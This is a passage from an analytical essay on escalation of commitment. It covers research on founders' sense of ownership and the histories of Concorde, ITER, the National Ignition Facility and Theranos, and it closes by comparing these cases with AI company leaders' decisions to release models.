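Ownership and commitment were strongly correlated (0.65, where 1 is a perfect correlation), and the link remained when Silla accounted for performance. But poor performance went with lower commitment, the reverse of what Staw had found, and ownership didn't change that pattern, since the interaction between ownership and poor performance was close to zero (p = 0.93). Entrepreneurs with a strong sense of ownership were more committed whether performance was good or poor, but they showed no sign of raising their commitment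 in response to poor performance, and Silla rejected all of his hypotheses.

Silla also looked for indirect routes from ownership to commitment, but found only weak evidence for them. When ventures did poorly, commitment seemed to depend more on the entrepreneur's estimate of the chance of success, how much success would mean, the team's shared sense of ownership, and the wish to protect ideas from other people. Of the nine interactions he tested, only the one involving the estimate of success passed the 5% significance threshold (p = 0.041). If there were no real effects, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 37% of the time, though that figure is only a rough guide here because his tests overlapped.

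Inflated estimates of success are still the route to persistence most worth testing again, because a founder who overestimates her chances can correctly ignore sunk costs and still carry on when she should stop. In Silla's data, people with a stronger sense of ownership also rated success as more likely, though the correlation was a moderate 0.38 and some of them may have had better companies.

Even the main result calls for caution, because the same people reported their sense of ownership and their commitment in a single survey, which can't show which came first. The two measures also overlap, since most people who feel that a company is theirs will also say that they care about its fate. Silla suggests several reasons why bad results didn't raise commitment. Entrepreneurs may be less averse to losses than managers are, an initial urge to invest more may fade over 18 months, and his single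 question couldn't distinguish a company near collapse from one merely behind plan.

### What a mission adds

If a founder trying to cure a disease stops, she risks looking incompetent and may also feel that she is abandoning the patients. In a 2014 study, Rebecca Schaumberg and Scott Wiltermuth concluded that the wish to see oneself as moral increases escalation on projects intended to benefit other people. This fits with the importance of ego threat in the wider literature, except that the threat is to people's view of themselves as good rather than competent.

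A common example is D.A.R.E., the American programme in which police officers teach schoolchildren to resist drugs. It was still receiving billions of dollars in the 2010s, although research since the 1990s had suggested that it didn't work. Moral self-regard may have helped to keep it going, but jobs, habit and its popularity with parents may have helped too. There is also much less evidence for the experimental finding than for the sunk-cost effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, which partly supported Staw, did not test that finding.

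A mission can also be a good reason to continue. Suppose spending another $100 million would give a 5% chance of a treatment worth $10 billion to patients. The expected benefit is $500 million, so society should want the work to go on. A company that could earn only $1 billion from the treatment would expect to earn $50 million, less than it would spend, and should stop if it cares only about profit. A mission-driven founder may therefore be right to continue where an ordinary business would quit, even if doing so looks stubborn.

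The same calculation can mislead her if she leaves out the harm. If the treatment also has a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of damage, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit, and she has spent $100 million for nothing. A large enough imagined benefit can justify almost any odds, and a founder who has given her life to a cause will find it hard to notice that she has exaggerated the benefit.

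Caring about a mission could equally make stopping easier. For example, a founder whose loyalty is to patients has a stronger reason than a profit-seeker to end a treatment when evidence shows it hurts them. The effect probably depends largely on whether the founder can imagine the mission succeeding without her company. This is an inference from the interview studies, in which founders who identified with something broader than one firm found it easier to treat a setback as the firm's problem. The inference matters for the leaders of AI companies, who often describe their work as a mission, but nobody has tested it on them.

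### Founders and hired chief executives

If founding a company distorts judgement, founders should differ from professional managers of similar companies. *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?* (Lee, Hwang and Chen, 2017) compared the two groups at large American companies in the S&P 1500.

Lee and colleagues used four measures: the tone of chief executives' tweets, the tone of their remarks on calls with investors, their earnings forecasts, and when they cashed in their stock options. They concluded that founders were more overconfident than other chief executives. The tone measures are the easiest to doubt, because a founder who sounds cheerful on Twitter may just be promoting the company. Forecasts and options are more informative, because a forecast can be checked against later profit, and an executive who holds on to options that a cautious person would cash in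 is risking personal wealth on the company.

The comparison can't show that founding a company makes people overconfident, since overconfident people may be more likely to found one. The study also didn't measure escalation. But it is the only evidence here on founders who run large companies, and like Silla's tentative result, it points to an inflated view of the chance of success.

Founders often get good results. They lead more than a tenth of the largest American firms, and *Patrolling the Securities Laws* cites research linking founder-led firms to higher valuations, higher returns on assets and cheaper borrowing. It also warns that founders tend to hold concentrated power and to see their firms as legacies. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) finds the literature split. Many studies report that founder-led firms perform better, and attribute this to innovation and more focused acquisitions.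 Others report worse performance, citing poor management skills or founders who are too entrenched to remove. Founders who still run a large company are also a select group, because many whose bets failed lost their companies or their jobs.

Stories about persistence have the same problem because they mostly feature famous people. Silla lists Thomas Edison, Walt Disney and Richard Branson among the people whose persistence paid off, and Elizabeth Holmes among those whose persistence cost investors hundreds of millions of dollars. Few people write books about the much larger number who persisted and quietly went broke. Still, new ventures nearly always get bad news early, and a founder who quit at the first sign of it would rarely finish anything. Cardon and colleagues warned that founders who identify only weakly with a venture may abandon it too soon.

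Even obsessive passion may sometimes be useful. A 2006 study of hockey players by Amiot and colleagues found that obsessively passionate athletes adjusted better in highly competitive leagues. Walsh and Cunningham found no such advantage among founders, but they studied only failed firms, so they could hardly have found that passion helps a firm survive.

It is unclear how far these findings apply to large firms. A founder with no staff can start a second project in an afternoon, as several in the workspace did. One who runs a company with thousands of employees and years of signed contracts can't step back as easily, but her board and senior colleagues may overrule her. A small firm on a failing course soon runs out of money and has to stop, whatever the founder feels, while a rich company can fund a mistake for years. Silla cites research suggesting that owners of small ventures concentrate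 on survival after a setback and hold their commitment steady, whereas larger firms focus on their ambitions and are more likely to increase it. If that is right, studies of small firms may understate how readily a large company escalates.

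## Concorde and fusion: how large programmes continue or stop

The contracts, jobs and alliances that grow up around a large organisation's project can keep it going after its own managers have stopped believing in it. The standard example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together. Large fusion experiments look similar from outside, since they have also run years late and billions over budget, but one eventually did what its builders had promised.

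### Four sources of commitment

In 1987 Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the causes of escalation into four groups. Project determinants are objective features of the project, such as the possible payoff, the cost of closing it down and the wait for results. Psychological determinants include self-justification and the urge to recover a loss. Social determinants come from other people, such as rivals or an audience that admires leaders who persist. Structural determinants lie in the organisation, where departments, suppliers and political backers come to depend on the project.

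Staw and Ross thought the groups tend to become dominant in that order. An organisation starts a project because its prospects look good. Early bad news is usually ambiguous, and psychological and social pressures push managers to invest more. By the time the news is plainly bad, so many people depend on the project that it can continue even if its managers want to stop. Their model case was Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver. After studying the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, which cost over $5 billion and never went into commercial service, they added pressures from outside the organisation, such as from governments.

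This is a useful checklist, but the order is based on a few case studies of projects that had gone badly. Researchers also disagree about how much each group matters. Mattei (2026), in *Social and Reputational Drivers of Sunk-Cost Sensitivity in Individual and Collective Decision-Making*, argues from three preregistered studies that social pressure matters more than cognitive bias, and that escalation fades when there is no audience or obligation. Dorison and colleagues had found that it did not fade when people chose in private.

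### A treaty without an exit

Concorde doesn't fit the order well, because its backers built in the structural commitment at the start.

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) draws on Cabinet papers and the recollections of people who worked on the aircraft. In 1959 a committee of British engineers recommended building a supersonic airliner. Nick Gardner, who later prepared the project's cost estimates, recalled that the committee included no economists. When the Cabinet considered a joint project with France in November 1962, R. A. Butler, the deputy prime minister, reported that most of his committee did not think the project could be justified by its economic return. The manufacturers expected the government to pay for development, and the state airline, BOAC, would have preferred to make no commitment. According to an official who was present, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, settled the matter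 by saying, "I am not going to allow De Gaulle to do it alone".

Britain and France signed a treaty on 29 November 1962, agreeing to share the work, spending and sales income equally. Its seven short articles set no ceiling on the cost and no terms for withdrawal (UK Government, *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft*, 1963). More than a decade later, a minister confirmed to Parliament that the treaty had no break clause (Hansard, 1973).

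This was the opposite of a stopping rule, and it seems to have been deliberate. In Owen, a former private secretary remembers the aviation minister Peter Thorneycroft explaining that nobody could start something so big with the French on the assumption that it would stop. A Foreign Office lawyer had heard that the British wanted to keep the French from backing out. Aubrey Jones, the minister who first proposed the partnership in 1959, admitted hoping that the Treasury would find a joint project difficult to cancel. These are memories from more than 30 years later, and officials who searched the files found no explanation. But all three accounts describe people trying to make it harder for others to stop. So little had been spent by then that past spending can hardly have misled them.

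### The attempt to withdraw

In October 1964 a new Labour government inherited a large balance-of-payments deficit and decided to cancel Concorde. Roy Jenkins, the aviation minister, learned of this on his third day in office. *A Treaty too Far?* describes how ministers then discovered that the agreement was a full international treaty, not a commercial contract, so cancelling might cost more than continuing. The government's lawyers advised that France would win a case at the international court in The Hague, and that damages could reach about £200 million. In January 1965 the government gave in and continued with the project.

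Besides the treaty, the government faced another obstacle to cancelling Concorde. It was also about to cancel the TSR-2 bomber, and Jenkins warned the Cabinet that the British Aircraft Corporation could not survive losing both, according to *When Missions Fail* (Kelsey, 2023), a study based on National Archives files.

It is unclear whether France would have sued, and Owen reports three accounts. Jenkins later heard hints that the French were close to dropping the project, and he came to think that a quiet approach would have ended it. An engineer who had been with him in Paris was sure that French officials meant to go to court. Many years afterwards, a civil servant from the Concorde division gathered that the French ministry's own lawyers had expected to lose. If the civil servant was right, fear of a weak legal claim helped keep the project going, though British ministers had no way of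 knowing the claim was weak.

### Later reviews

Ministers reconsidered Concorde every few months for the next decade. In June 1966 the Cabinet Secretary, Burke Trend, told the prime minister, Harold Wilson, that the economic case for withdrawing was stronger than ever. Britain had spent about £40 million and would have to spend another £145 million before the aircraft could carry passengers. Trend still advised continuing unless the French wanted to stop.

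In 1967 Peter Champion of the British Aircraft Corporation forecast Concorde's weight, cost and delivery date from the record of earlier projects. His weight estimate of 400,000 pounds was within about 1% of the final figure. The managing director told him to tear the paper up, but came to accept the forecast over the following months.

The clearest set of sums in Owen comes from a Cabinet meeting in January 1968. Ministers heard that cancelling would save about £200 million but would bring £50 million in charges from British firms and up to £200 million in damages. They could also wait until 1969, when technical failure might give them lawful grounds to leave. Put as future costs, the choices were roughly these:

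| Choice in January 1968 | Future cost to Britain |
| --- | --- |
| Cancel now and pay full damages | £250 million |
| Cancel now and pay no damages | £50 million |
| Wait until 1969, then leave lawfully | £150 million |
| Continue to the end | £200 million |

Cancelling Concorde at once was cheaper than continuing to the end if the chance of paying full damages was below 75%, and cheaper than waiting if it was below 50%. The Attorney-General saw no legal grounds for withdrawing and advised against it. Given that advice, waiting was the sensible choice. These figures exclude jobs and diplomacy, which mostly favoured continuing. The government continued, and in February announced a £125 million loan for production.

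Ministers who postponed a decision on Concorde could postpone it again at the next review. In June 1970 officials at the Ministry of Technology told their new minister, Geoffrey Rippon, that Concorde was not an economic project. They warned that waiting for the test flights at twice the speed of sound, due in 1971, would in effect commit Britain for good. Rippon told the Cabinet that it was too early to judge, and Kelsey found that he left out much of what his officials had said. Another minister, whose department wanted him to argue for cancellation, avoided the question. A new policy unit reported in November 1971, when Britain was negotiating to join the European Economic Community. Its head, Lord Rothschild, wrote, "Concorde is a commercial disaster. It should never have been started," but the unit favoured continuing for political reasons.

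### What Concorde cost and who bought it

| Date | Estimated development cost | Expected sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | £75–95 million | 150–500 |
| 1962 | £150–170 million | Fewer than 170 |
| 1966–67 | £550–600 million | 150 |
| 1973 | £1,065 million | About 40 |
| Outcome | About £1,100 million | 9 |

Some of this growth is less damning than it looks. San José State University attributes about a third of the increase up to 1973 to inflation, another third to extra development work, and a fifth to mistakes in the original estimates.

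The sales forecasts were worse. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved places in the queue for 74 aircraft, but the reservations committed them to almost nothing. Pan American dropped out in January 1973 and the rest of the market collapsed. In July 1974 Wilson and the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, agreed to finish 16 aircraft and build no more. British Airways and Air France had ordered nine between them, and the governments later gave them five more that no other airline would buy.

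Owen puts the cost of the whole programme at more than £1,700 million, of which British taxpayers paid about £880 million. In 1977 the economist David Henderson, who had worked at the aviation ministry, published a cost-benefit analysis of Concorde and a British nuclear reactor programme. Kelsey reports that Henderson estimated their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices. According to Soft Machines' *Revisiting the UK's nuclear AGR programme*, Henderson's upper estimate for the reactors was £2.1 billion, which would leave about £2.3 billion for Concorde. This figure is a net loss to the country, so it isn't directly comparable with what taxpayers spent.

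Henderson thought that nobody in government had learned anything. Kelsey disagrees, pointing out that planners in the 1960s had expected to build about 150 aircraft. In 1973 the manufacturers asked for another £150 million to develop a better version, and officials opposed the request. The 1974 agreement was therefore a de-escalation, even though the programme survived.

Finishing the 16 aircraft may have been reasonable by then. According to Hansard, a minister told Parliament that finishing them would leave the balance of payments between £30 million worse off and £10 million better off by 1986, depending on sales. Those figures cover foreign trade, not profit, but they are small compared with what the two countries had already spent.

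### Whether Concorde was a "Concorde fallacy"

The term "Concorde fallacy", now another name for the sunk cost fallacy, comes from biology. In 1976 Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle criticised the idea that an animal should be less willing to desert its young the more it has already invested in them. The decision should depend on how much further investment these offspring need compared with starting again. Reasoning from past investment instead became known as the Concorde fallacy.

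The Cabinet papers give only weak support for the term "Concorde fallacy". Britain had spent little when Labour tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, and most of the spending was still to come in 1966. Ministers were repeatedly persuaded by arguments about damages, relations with France and the survival of the aircraft industry. These were all future consequences, which decision-makers should count under the forward-looking rule.

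There are traces of sunk-cost thinking, though. In 1964 the top official at the aviation ministry told the Treasury that someone should have stopped Concorde before it had absorbed so much money and industrial effort. A civil servant who joined the project in 1969 remembered a constant feeling that all would be well after the next obstacle. Jenkins feared that paying £200 million in damages would hurt the government for years, because voters would pay less attention to the money saved than to the money paid out for nothing. His fear resembles the dislike of appearing wasteful that Arkes and Blumer described. Officials are unlikely to write in a Cabinet paper that they want to continue because of what they have spent, so the documents may understate this motive.

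Continuing Concorde in 1965 and 1968 probably doesn't count as escalation, given the legal advice ministers had. The case for calling it escalation is stronger in 1970, when officials in two departments favoured cancelling and their ministers kept much of the reasoning from the Cabinet.

### ITER's changing schedule

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms. ITER, an experimental reactor under construction in southern France, is meant to hold a very hot gas, called a plasma, in a magnetic field and produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. Its seven members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and the United States.

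When ITER's members founded the organisation in 2006, they expected to pay about €5 billion and make the first plasma in 2016. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the estimate had reached about €15 billion by 2010, and that the date moved to 2019, then 2020, then 2025. Under the plan announced in 2024, operations will start in 2034. IFPiLM's *ITER's new project baseline* gives 2039 for the first use of deuterium and tritium, the fuel needed for full fusion power, and puts the extra cost at €5 billion. The total is now well over €20 billion, but nobody can give an exact figure because members contribute mostly finished parts instead of cash.

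The eighteen-year slip in the starting date is partly due to a change in what counts as starting. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* explains that first plasma in the 2016 plan was only a brief, low-energy test of the machine. The new plan skips that test and begins with a more complete reactor. The four-year slip in deuterium-tritium operation, from 2035 to 2039, is a fairer measure of the latest delay.

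A project baseline is the agreed scope, schedule and cost against which managers measure progress (ITER, 2024). ITER reports that by this measure it was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025. Workers installed the fifth section of the reactor vessel in May 2026 and the last of six central magnet modules in June, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026). But the baseline is the 2024 plan, so the comparison leaves out two decades of missed dates. Resetting the baseline could help if it stops managers from gambling to recover old losses. It also makes it easier to forget those missed dates, which are evidence about whether ITER will meet its 2034 target.

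Unlike the Concorde partners, ITER's members included a withdrawal clause in their treaty. After ten years, any member except the European host may leave, but it still owes its share of the construction cost, so leaving now would save little. Funding is a more practical check on the project. According to Barabaschi (2025), the Council has approved the costs only to the end of 2028, and even that approval depends on the member governments.

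### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, instead fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a peppercorn-sized capsule of fuel. Its main purpose is to help the United States maintain nuclear weapons without test explosions. Ignition, the goal in its name, means getting more fusion energy out of the fuel than the lasers deliver to the target.

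Construction began in 1997 with a budget of a little over $1 billion. In June 1999 the energy secretary announced that the project was on time and on budget, but within three months he learned that it was neither. The laboratory finished the facility in 2009, more than five years late, for about $3.5 billion. Computer simulations had predicted success, but the facility did not achieve ignition by its deadline, the end of September 2012. The lasers delivered over 1,600 kilojoules, and the best shots returned only a few kilojoules.

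The government gave more of the laser's time to weapons research, while the scientists changed the shape of the laser pulse and later the capsule. In 2016 an official review questioned whether the facility could ever achieve ignition in its existing form. In August 2021 one shot produced about 1,350 kilojoules, but attempts to repeat it fell well short. On 5 December 2022 the facility achieved ignition, producing 3,150 kilojoules from 2,050 kilojoules of laser energy. In April 2025 it produced 8,600 kilojoules from 2,080, more than four times the laser energy. It is still far from being a power station, because the lasers draw roughly 300,000 kilojoules from the grid for each shot.

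In 2013 the project looked like a textbook case of escalation. It had tripled its budget, missed its central goal and asked for more money. Its later success doesn't prove that continuing was right, but it shows that lateness and overspending are unreliable signs of escalation.

### When it is rational to persist

In 1987, the management scholar Michael Bowen argued that people in many escalation studies are facing a dilemma rather than making an error, because the feedback they receive doesn't clearly show that the project is failing. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) describes a computer model in which managers who make no decision errors still invest past the point where benefits equal costs. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) uses an updated model to simulate successful projects and withdrawals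 as well. These simulations show that overspending can happen without bias, but not how often it does.

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) goes further and argues that reacting to sunk costs is often rational. Past spending can carry information, a reputation for finishing projects can be valuable, and someone short of money or time may be unable to start again. Trend made the reputation argument in 1966, warning that withdrawing from Concorde would make other European countries doubt Britain's reliability.

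The information argument is the least intuitive, so an invented example may help. Engineers have ten designs to try, at $100 million each. There is a 50% chance that one of them works, each is equally likely to be the one, and success is worth $1.5 billion. Because the engineers stop when a design works, they would spend $775 million on average for an expected return of $750 million, so the project isn't quite worth starting. Suppose they start anyway and spend $600 million on six designs that fail. The chance that one of the other four works is now only 29%, but trying them would cost $357 million on average for an expected return of $429 million, so the project has become worth finishing.

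This works because each failure rules out one design from a short list. If the engineers add a new idea whenever an old one fails, six failures mostly suggest that they don't know how to solve the problem.

Past spending can also act as a reminder. *Mnemonomics* (2011) treats the sunk cost bias as a makeshift way to cope with limited memory. A manager who has forgotten why she approved a project can infer from the large sum she spent that she once had good reasons. The inference misleads her if those reasons were poor or if circumstances have since changed.

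All these defences are too easy to use. Someone who wants to see the feedback on a real project as ambiguous nearly always can. Almost eight years after the treaty, Rippon was still saying it was too early to judge Concorde.

### Telling the cases apart at the time

Whether more work could solve a programme's problems was a better sign of its prospects than whether it was late. By the mid-1960s, Concorde's worst problem was commercial. Trend reported in 1966 that the aircraft would cost 25% to 35% more to operate than ordinary jets, and that its sonic boom might restrict where it could fly. The engineers went on to solve very hard technical problems, but airlines still didn't want the aircraft. At the National Ignition Facility, the problem was the physics, which the next experiment would test.

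The two programmes' results also moved in opposite directions. Trend told Wilson in 1967 that Concorde's weight, noise, cost and sonic boom got worse every time anyone looked at them. The laser's best yield rose from a few kilojoules in 2012 to more than 50 in 2018. The laser was useful for weapons research even if it never achieved ignition, whereas a Concorde that airlines wouldn't buy had little other use. According to Kelsey, a 1971 study found no strong evidence of technological benefits for Concorde's suppliers.

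None of this would have settled whether to continue in 2016, when the laser's best yield was still less than a fiftieth of the energy going in. A government could reasonably have ended the ignition experiments then, though the decision would have proved unlucky. The decision would have been easier to judge if officials had stated beforehand what yield they expected and by what date.

ITER is harder to assess than either, because its most important test is not due until 2039. Until then, its members will get plenty of feedback about cost and schedule but very little about whether the reactor can do what it is being built to do.

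## Theranos: a founder who deployed before the technology worked

Theranos was a blood-testing company in California. Unlike ITER, it got test results every day, and many of them were bad. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, used its machine on patients anyway. Most of the evidence comes from her criminal trial, and much of it is disputed testimony.

### The machine and the early doubts

Holmes started Theranos at 19, wanting to run blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip instead of tubes drawn from a vein. *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeals court opinion that upheld her conviction, dates the founding to 2003. The company developed about 300 small-sample tests, but only 12 ever ran on its own machine, the Edison. It ran the rest of its laboratory's tests on other manufacturers' machines, some modified to take small samples. A more ambitious device, the miniLab, never tested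 a patient's blood.

Early feedback from drug companies was mixed. GlaxoSmithKline wrote in 2008 that the system "provided quality data", but Pfizer told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. By 2009 Theranos could barely pay its staff. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, Holmes's romantic partner, guaranteed a loan and then joined as president. A sensible founder could still have carried on at this point.

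In April 2010, Holmes sent the pharmacy chain Walgreens favourable reports on the device bearing the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies. She described them as independent reports by those companies, but Theranos had written them, and she admitted at trial that she had added the logos herself. Walgreens agreed that year to offer Theranos tests in its stores. The deception therefore began more than three years before the first patient test.

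### The launch in September 2013

Walgreens made its next payment conditional on a launch by September 2013. That summer no version of the device was ready, and according to prosecutors, Theranos had not validated any tests for patient use on any version. Holmes's lawyers maintained that scientists validated the Edison's tests before patient use. Several scientists resigned. According to trial testimony, Holmes answered their concerns by saying that she had made a promise to the customer and had little choice but to go ahead.

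Holmes could have delayed deployment, but that would have been expensive. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and it lost $57 million the first year and $92 million the second. In November 2013, Balwani told her that the company had $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. At that rate, the money would last less than eight weeks.

Instead of cancelling the launch, Theranos could also have opened in Walgreens without the Edison, since it already ran most tests on other companies' machines. Holmes's lawyers put the laboratory's output at 8 million results or more. The Edison produced some 50,000 to 60,000 of those in 2014 and 2015, less than 1%. Patients would have lost almost nothing if Theranos had retired it, but Holmes would have had to give up the claim she was raising money on, that Theranos tested blood on a revolutionary machine of its own.

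The forward-looking rule leads to different conclusions about the research and the patient tests. More research on the device may have been worth funding, and in 2015 the US Food and Drug Administration approved one test, for a herpes virus, on the newer system. Using the Edison on patients let them give less blood but risked a wrong diagnosis when a reliable machine was available, so the rule would have favoured stopping its use on patients.

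Hardly anyone inside Theranos could have made Holmes stop. Her special class of shares gave her almost complete voting control, so she could replace directors who turned against her. The board included George Shultz, a former secretary of state, and James Mattis, a general who had commanded American forces in the Middle East. Their experience was in government and war, so they relied on management to explain the laboratory's results.

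Balwani's influence is harder to judge. Holmes alleged that he had abused her during their relationship, which he denied, and the court tried them separately as a result. If he controlled her decisions at work, she was less free to stop than her title suggests. But she acknowledged that, as chief executive, "ultimately all roads" led to her.

### Warnings from the laboratory

Before testing patients' blood, laboratory staff run a quality control check, in which they test a sample whose contents they know and see whether the result falls within an acceptable range. Erika Cheung, a new graduate who did this work from October 2013 to April 2014, testified that about one check in four failed on the Edison. Staff did not use machines that failed, but Cheung also doubted the results from those that passed.

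Cheung's colleague Tyler Shultz, the board member's grandson, took similar concerns directly to Holmes. So did Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory director. Another laboratory director, Mark Pandori, compared the Edison with conventional machines on the same tests and found large differences. Nguyen records that employees raised concerns with Holmes and Balwani as problems arose, but the two dismissed them or blamed something other than the device. In texts to each other, they called the laboratory a "disaster zone".

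Some patients received frightening results that were wrong. One woman's test indicated that she had HIV, which two later tests ruled out. Another woman's results suggested that she was miscarrying, but her pregnancy was healthy.

Rosendorff resigned in November 2014, saying he had felt pressure to vouch for results he didn't trust. As laboratory director, he answered to regulators for the laboratory's work, which made his role the nearest thing Theranos had to an internal check. The company replaced him with Sunil Dhawan, Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours in a year. The federal laboratory regulator, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), later held Dhawan responsible for every deficiency it found.

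Walgreens had more success in restraining Theranos because it tracked how many customers had blood drawn from a vein. Theranos had promised to keep the share below 10%, but it never fell below 40%. By August 2014, Walgreens had cut its plan for 2015 from 500 stores to 200, though it still didn't know how few tests ran on the Edison.

Investors knew even less. Prosecutors contrasted what Holmes told them in 2013 and 2014 with what witnesses and company records showed:

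| What investors heard | What the evidence showed |
| --- | --- |
| The device could run tests under more than 1,000 billing codes | It never ran more than 12 kinds of test |
| American forces used it on the battlefield | They never did |
| Military and drug-company work had earned over $200 million | It had earned about $10 million |
| Revenue in 2014 would be $140 million | It was $150,000 |
| Theranos would be in 900 Walgreens stores in 2015 | Walgreens planned 200 |

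### Exposure and collapse

By July 2015 the laboratory had stopped using the Edison. Holmes did not announce this as a correction and kept defending the machine in public. She had learned that spring that John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* was investigating Theranos. She and Balwani identified Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff as likely sources, and she tried to silence them by threatening lawsuits. At trial she admitted that she had been aggressive and said she regretted it.

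Carreyrou's article, published on 15 October 2015, reported that the device had severe limitations and that Theranos did most of its testing on other companies' machines. Holmes then said on live television that the company's own device could run every test the laboratory offered, although the laboratory was using it for none of them at the time.

CMS inspectors had arrived unannounced a few weeks earlier. Fortune (2016) reported that they had also found problems on their previous visit, in December 2013. Prosecutors said Holmes had arranged the route of that visit so that inspectors saw only other manufacturers' machines. On the later visit, the inspectors found conditions that put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy", and on 25 January 2016 CMS gave the laboratory ten days to show that it had removed the danger.

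Theranos replied that the inspection did not reflect the laboratory's current state and that the most serious finding concerned only hematology. In March, CMS rejected the company's corrections as not credible and proposed revoking the laboratory's licence and imposing a two-year ban, according to Dark Daily (2016), a trade publication.

Holmes hired an experienced laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, to answer the inspectors. He reviewed the quality control data for 2014 and 2015 and concluded that the Edison had apparently not been performing "from the very beginning". Holmes told him that the laboratory's procedures were at fault, not the machine. In March 2016, Theranos voided every patient result the Edison had produced in those two years. Das testified that regulations required this, so the decision is weak evidence that Holmes had changed her mind.

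The company closed its laboratory in late 2016. In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Holmes and Balwani of raising more than $700 million through fraud (SEC, *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018). Holmes settled without admitting the charges and gave up her voting control. She also paid $500,000, returned shares and accepted a ten-year ban on running a public company (SEC, *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani*, 2018). Theranos dissolved later that year.

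### What the juries found

Holmes stood trial in late 2021 and Balwani in early 2022, before different juries.

| Charge | Holmes | Balwani |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy to defraud investors | Guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors in late 2013 | No verdict | Guilty |
| Fraud on three investors in 2014 | Guilty | Guilty |
| Conspiracy to defraud patients | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Fraud on patients | Not guilty on three counts; prosecutors dropped a fourth | Guilty on four counts |

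The acquittals mean that prosecutors had not proved Holmes set out to defraud patients. They do not show that the jury thought the tests were accurate, or that Holmes believed they were. Balwani ran the patient laboratory, and the evidence tied him more closely than Holmes to the false results and the advertisements. The split between the 2013 and 2014 investors also does not show when she began to lie. The 2013 buyers already owned shares and the 2014 buyers were new, which could also explain the split, and the jury gave no reasons.

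The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay a total of $452 million. The appeals court upheld all of this in February 2025. It agreed with the defence that parts of the testimony from Das, Rosendorff and Pandori were expert opinion, and that the trial court should have screened them as such. But it found any error harmless, partly because prosecutors had shown that Holmes misled investors about many subjects besides the machine's reliability. In December 2025 the court declined to rehear the case.

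Holmes has since asked President Trump to shorten her sentence (ABC News, *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence*, 2026). She was still in prison in September, when Faheid's *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (2026) gave August 2027 as the date of her move. Balwani's last appeal failed in October (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

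### A trapped believer or a deliberate deceiver

On one reading, Holmes believed in the technology and could not give it up. Her lawyer told appeals judges in 2024 that she and many good people at Theranos thought it worked (Courthouse News). Some evidence supports this. In 2010 a senior scientist told her that the newer system's results were "fully equivalent" to those of a conventional laboratory. Theranos also sent its data to regulators and obtained nearly 150 American patents.

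She also never sold a share, although her stake was once worth an estimated $4.5 billion (Fortune, 2024). A swindler who expected a collapse would normally take some money out, so this is probably the best single piece of evidence that she was sincere. It is not conclusive, because the shares did not trade publicly, a sale by the founder might have alarmed other investors, and she had fame and control to protect as well as money.

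The other reading is that Holmes deceived people knowingly and for gain. The added logos and the invented military work are hard to explain as wishful thinking, and so are the demonstrations for important visitors. Guests believed the Edison or miniLab in front of them was analysing their blood, but the device was running a program that did nothing, and staff secretly tested some of the samples on another company's machine. Someone confident in the device would have let it run the test. Holmes also couldn't learn anything from demonstrations staged so that they couldn't fail.

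Both readings may be partly right. Holmes's lies show that she knew what the device could not do at the time, but she may still have expected it to work later. A founder who thinks success is a year away may fake a demonstration to survive the year. Each lie then makes stopping harder, because stopping would expose it. By 2014, Holmes would have lost her company, her reputation and perhaps her freedom if she had ended the project. Her own deception had created much of that risk, so the risk explains why she continued but does not justify it.

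The verdict can't settle Holmes's motives. To convict, the jury had to find that she intended to deceive investors and cheat them out of their money, but it did not have to decide whether she hoped they would eventually get rich. A founder who lies to investors about this year's revenue commits fraud even if she expects next year's to be enormous.

Holmes's private texts are better evidence than anything she said to an audience, but they fit either reading. In one exchange, she and Balwani agreed to "stop fighting fires by not creating them", which could come from people trying to fix a laboratory or from people worried about being caught. Her later posts on X are little help because her husband has run the account since she went to prison, according to Novak (2026), in *Elizabeth Holmes's Social Media Feed Hits Different*.

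Theranos is therefore a reasonable example of escalation in one narrow respect, its testing of patients on the Edison. It is a weaker example of founder identity causing escalation, because money, fear of exposure and a threatened contract would have put the same pressure on a hired chief executive.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Unlike the Edison, leading AI models work, and customers can see this for themselves when a model writes a working program. The dispute is over the harm these models might cause, including to people who never use them. A chief executive who releases one despite bad safety results may be making a serious mistake, but she is not selling a product that doesn't work.

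Bad news about a Theranos test was also easier to check than bad news about an AI model's dangers. A patient who doubted a Theranos result could go to another laboratory and have an answer within days, but no comparable test can establish whether a new model will help someone carry out a catastrophic attack next year. An AI founder can therefore remain honestly uncertain for much longer than Holmes could, and critics will find it harder to prove the founder wrong.

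Theranos also had to deceive investors because it had almost no revenue. An AI company with a popular product can pay for its next model partly from sales, with no need to hide anything. OpenAI itself announced that Astra had reached its Critical threshold. At such a company, the danger of escalation is that leaders could publish an alarming result, sincerely judge it acceptable and carry on.

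## How attachment to AGI could change a release decision

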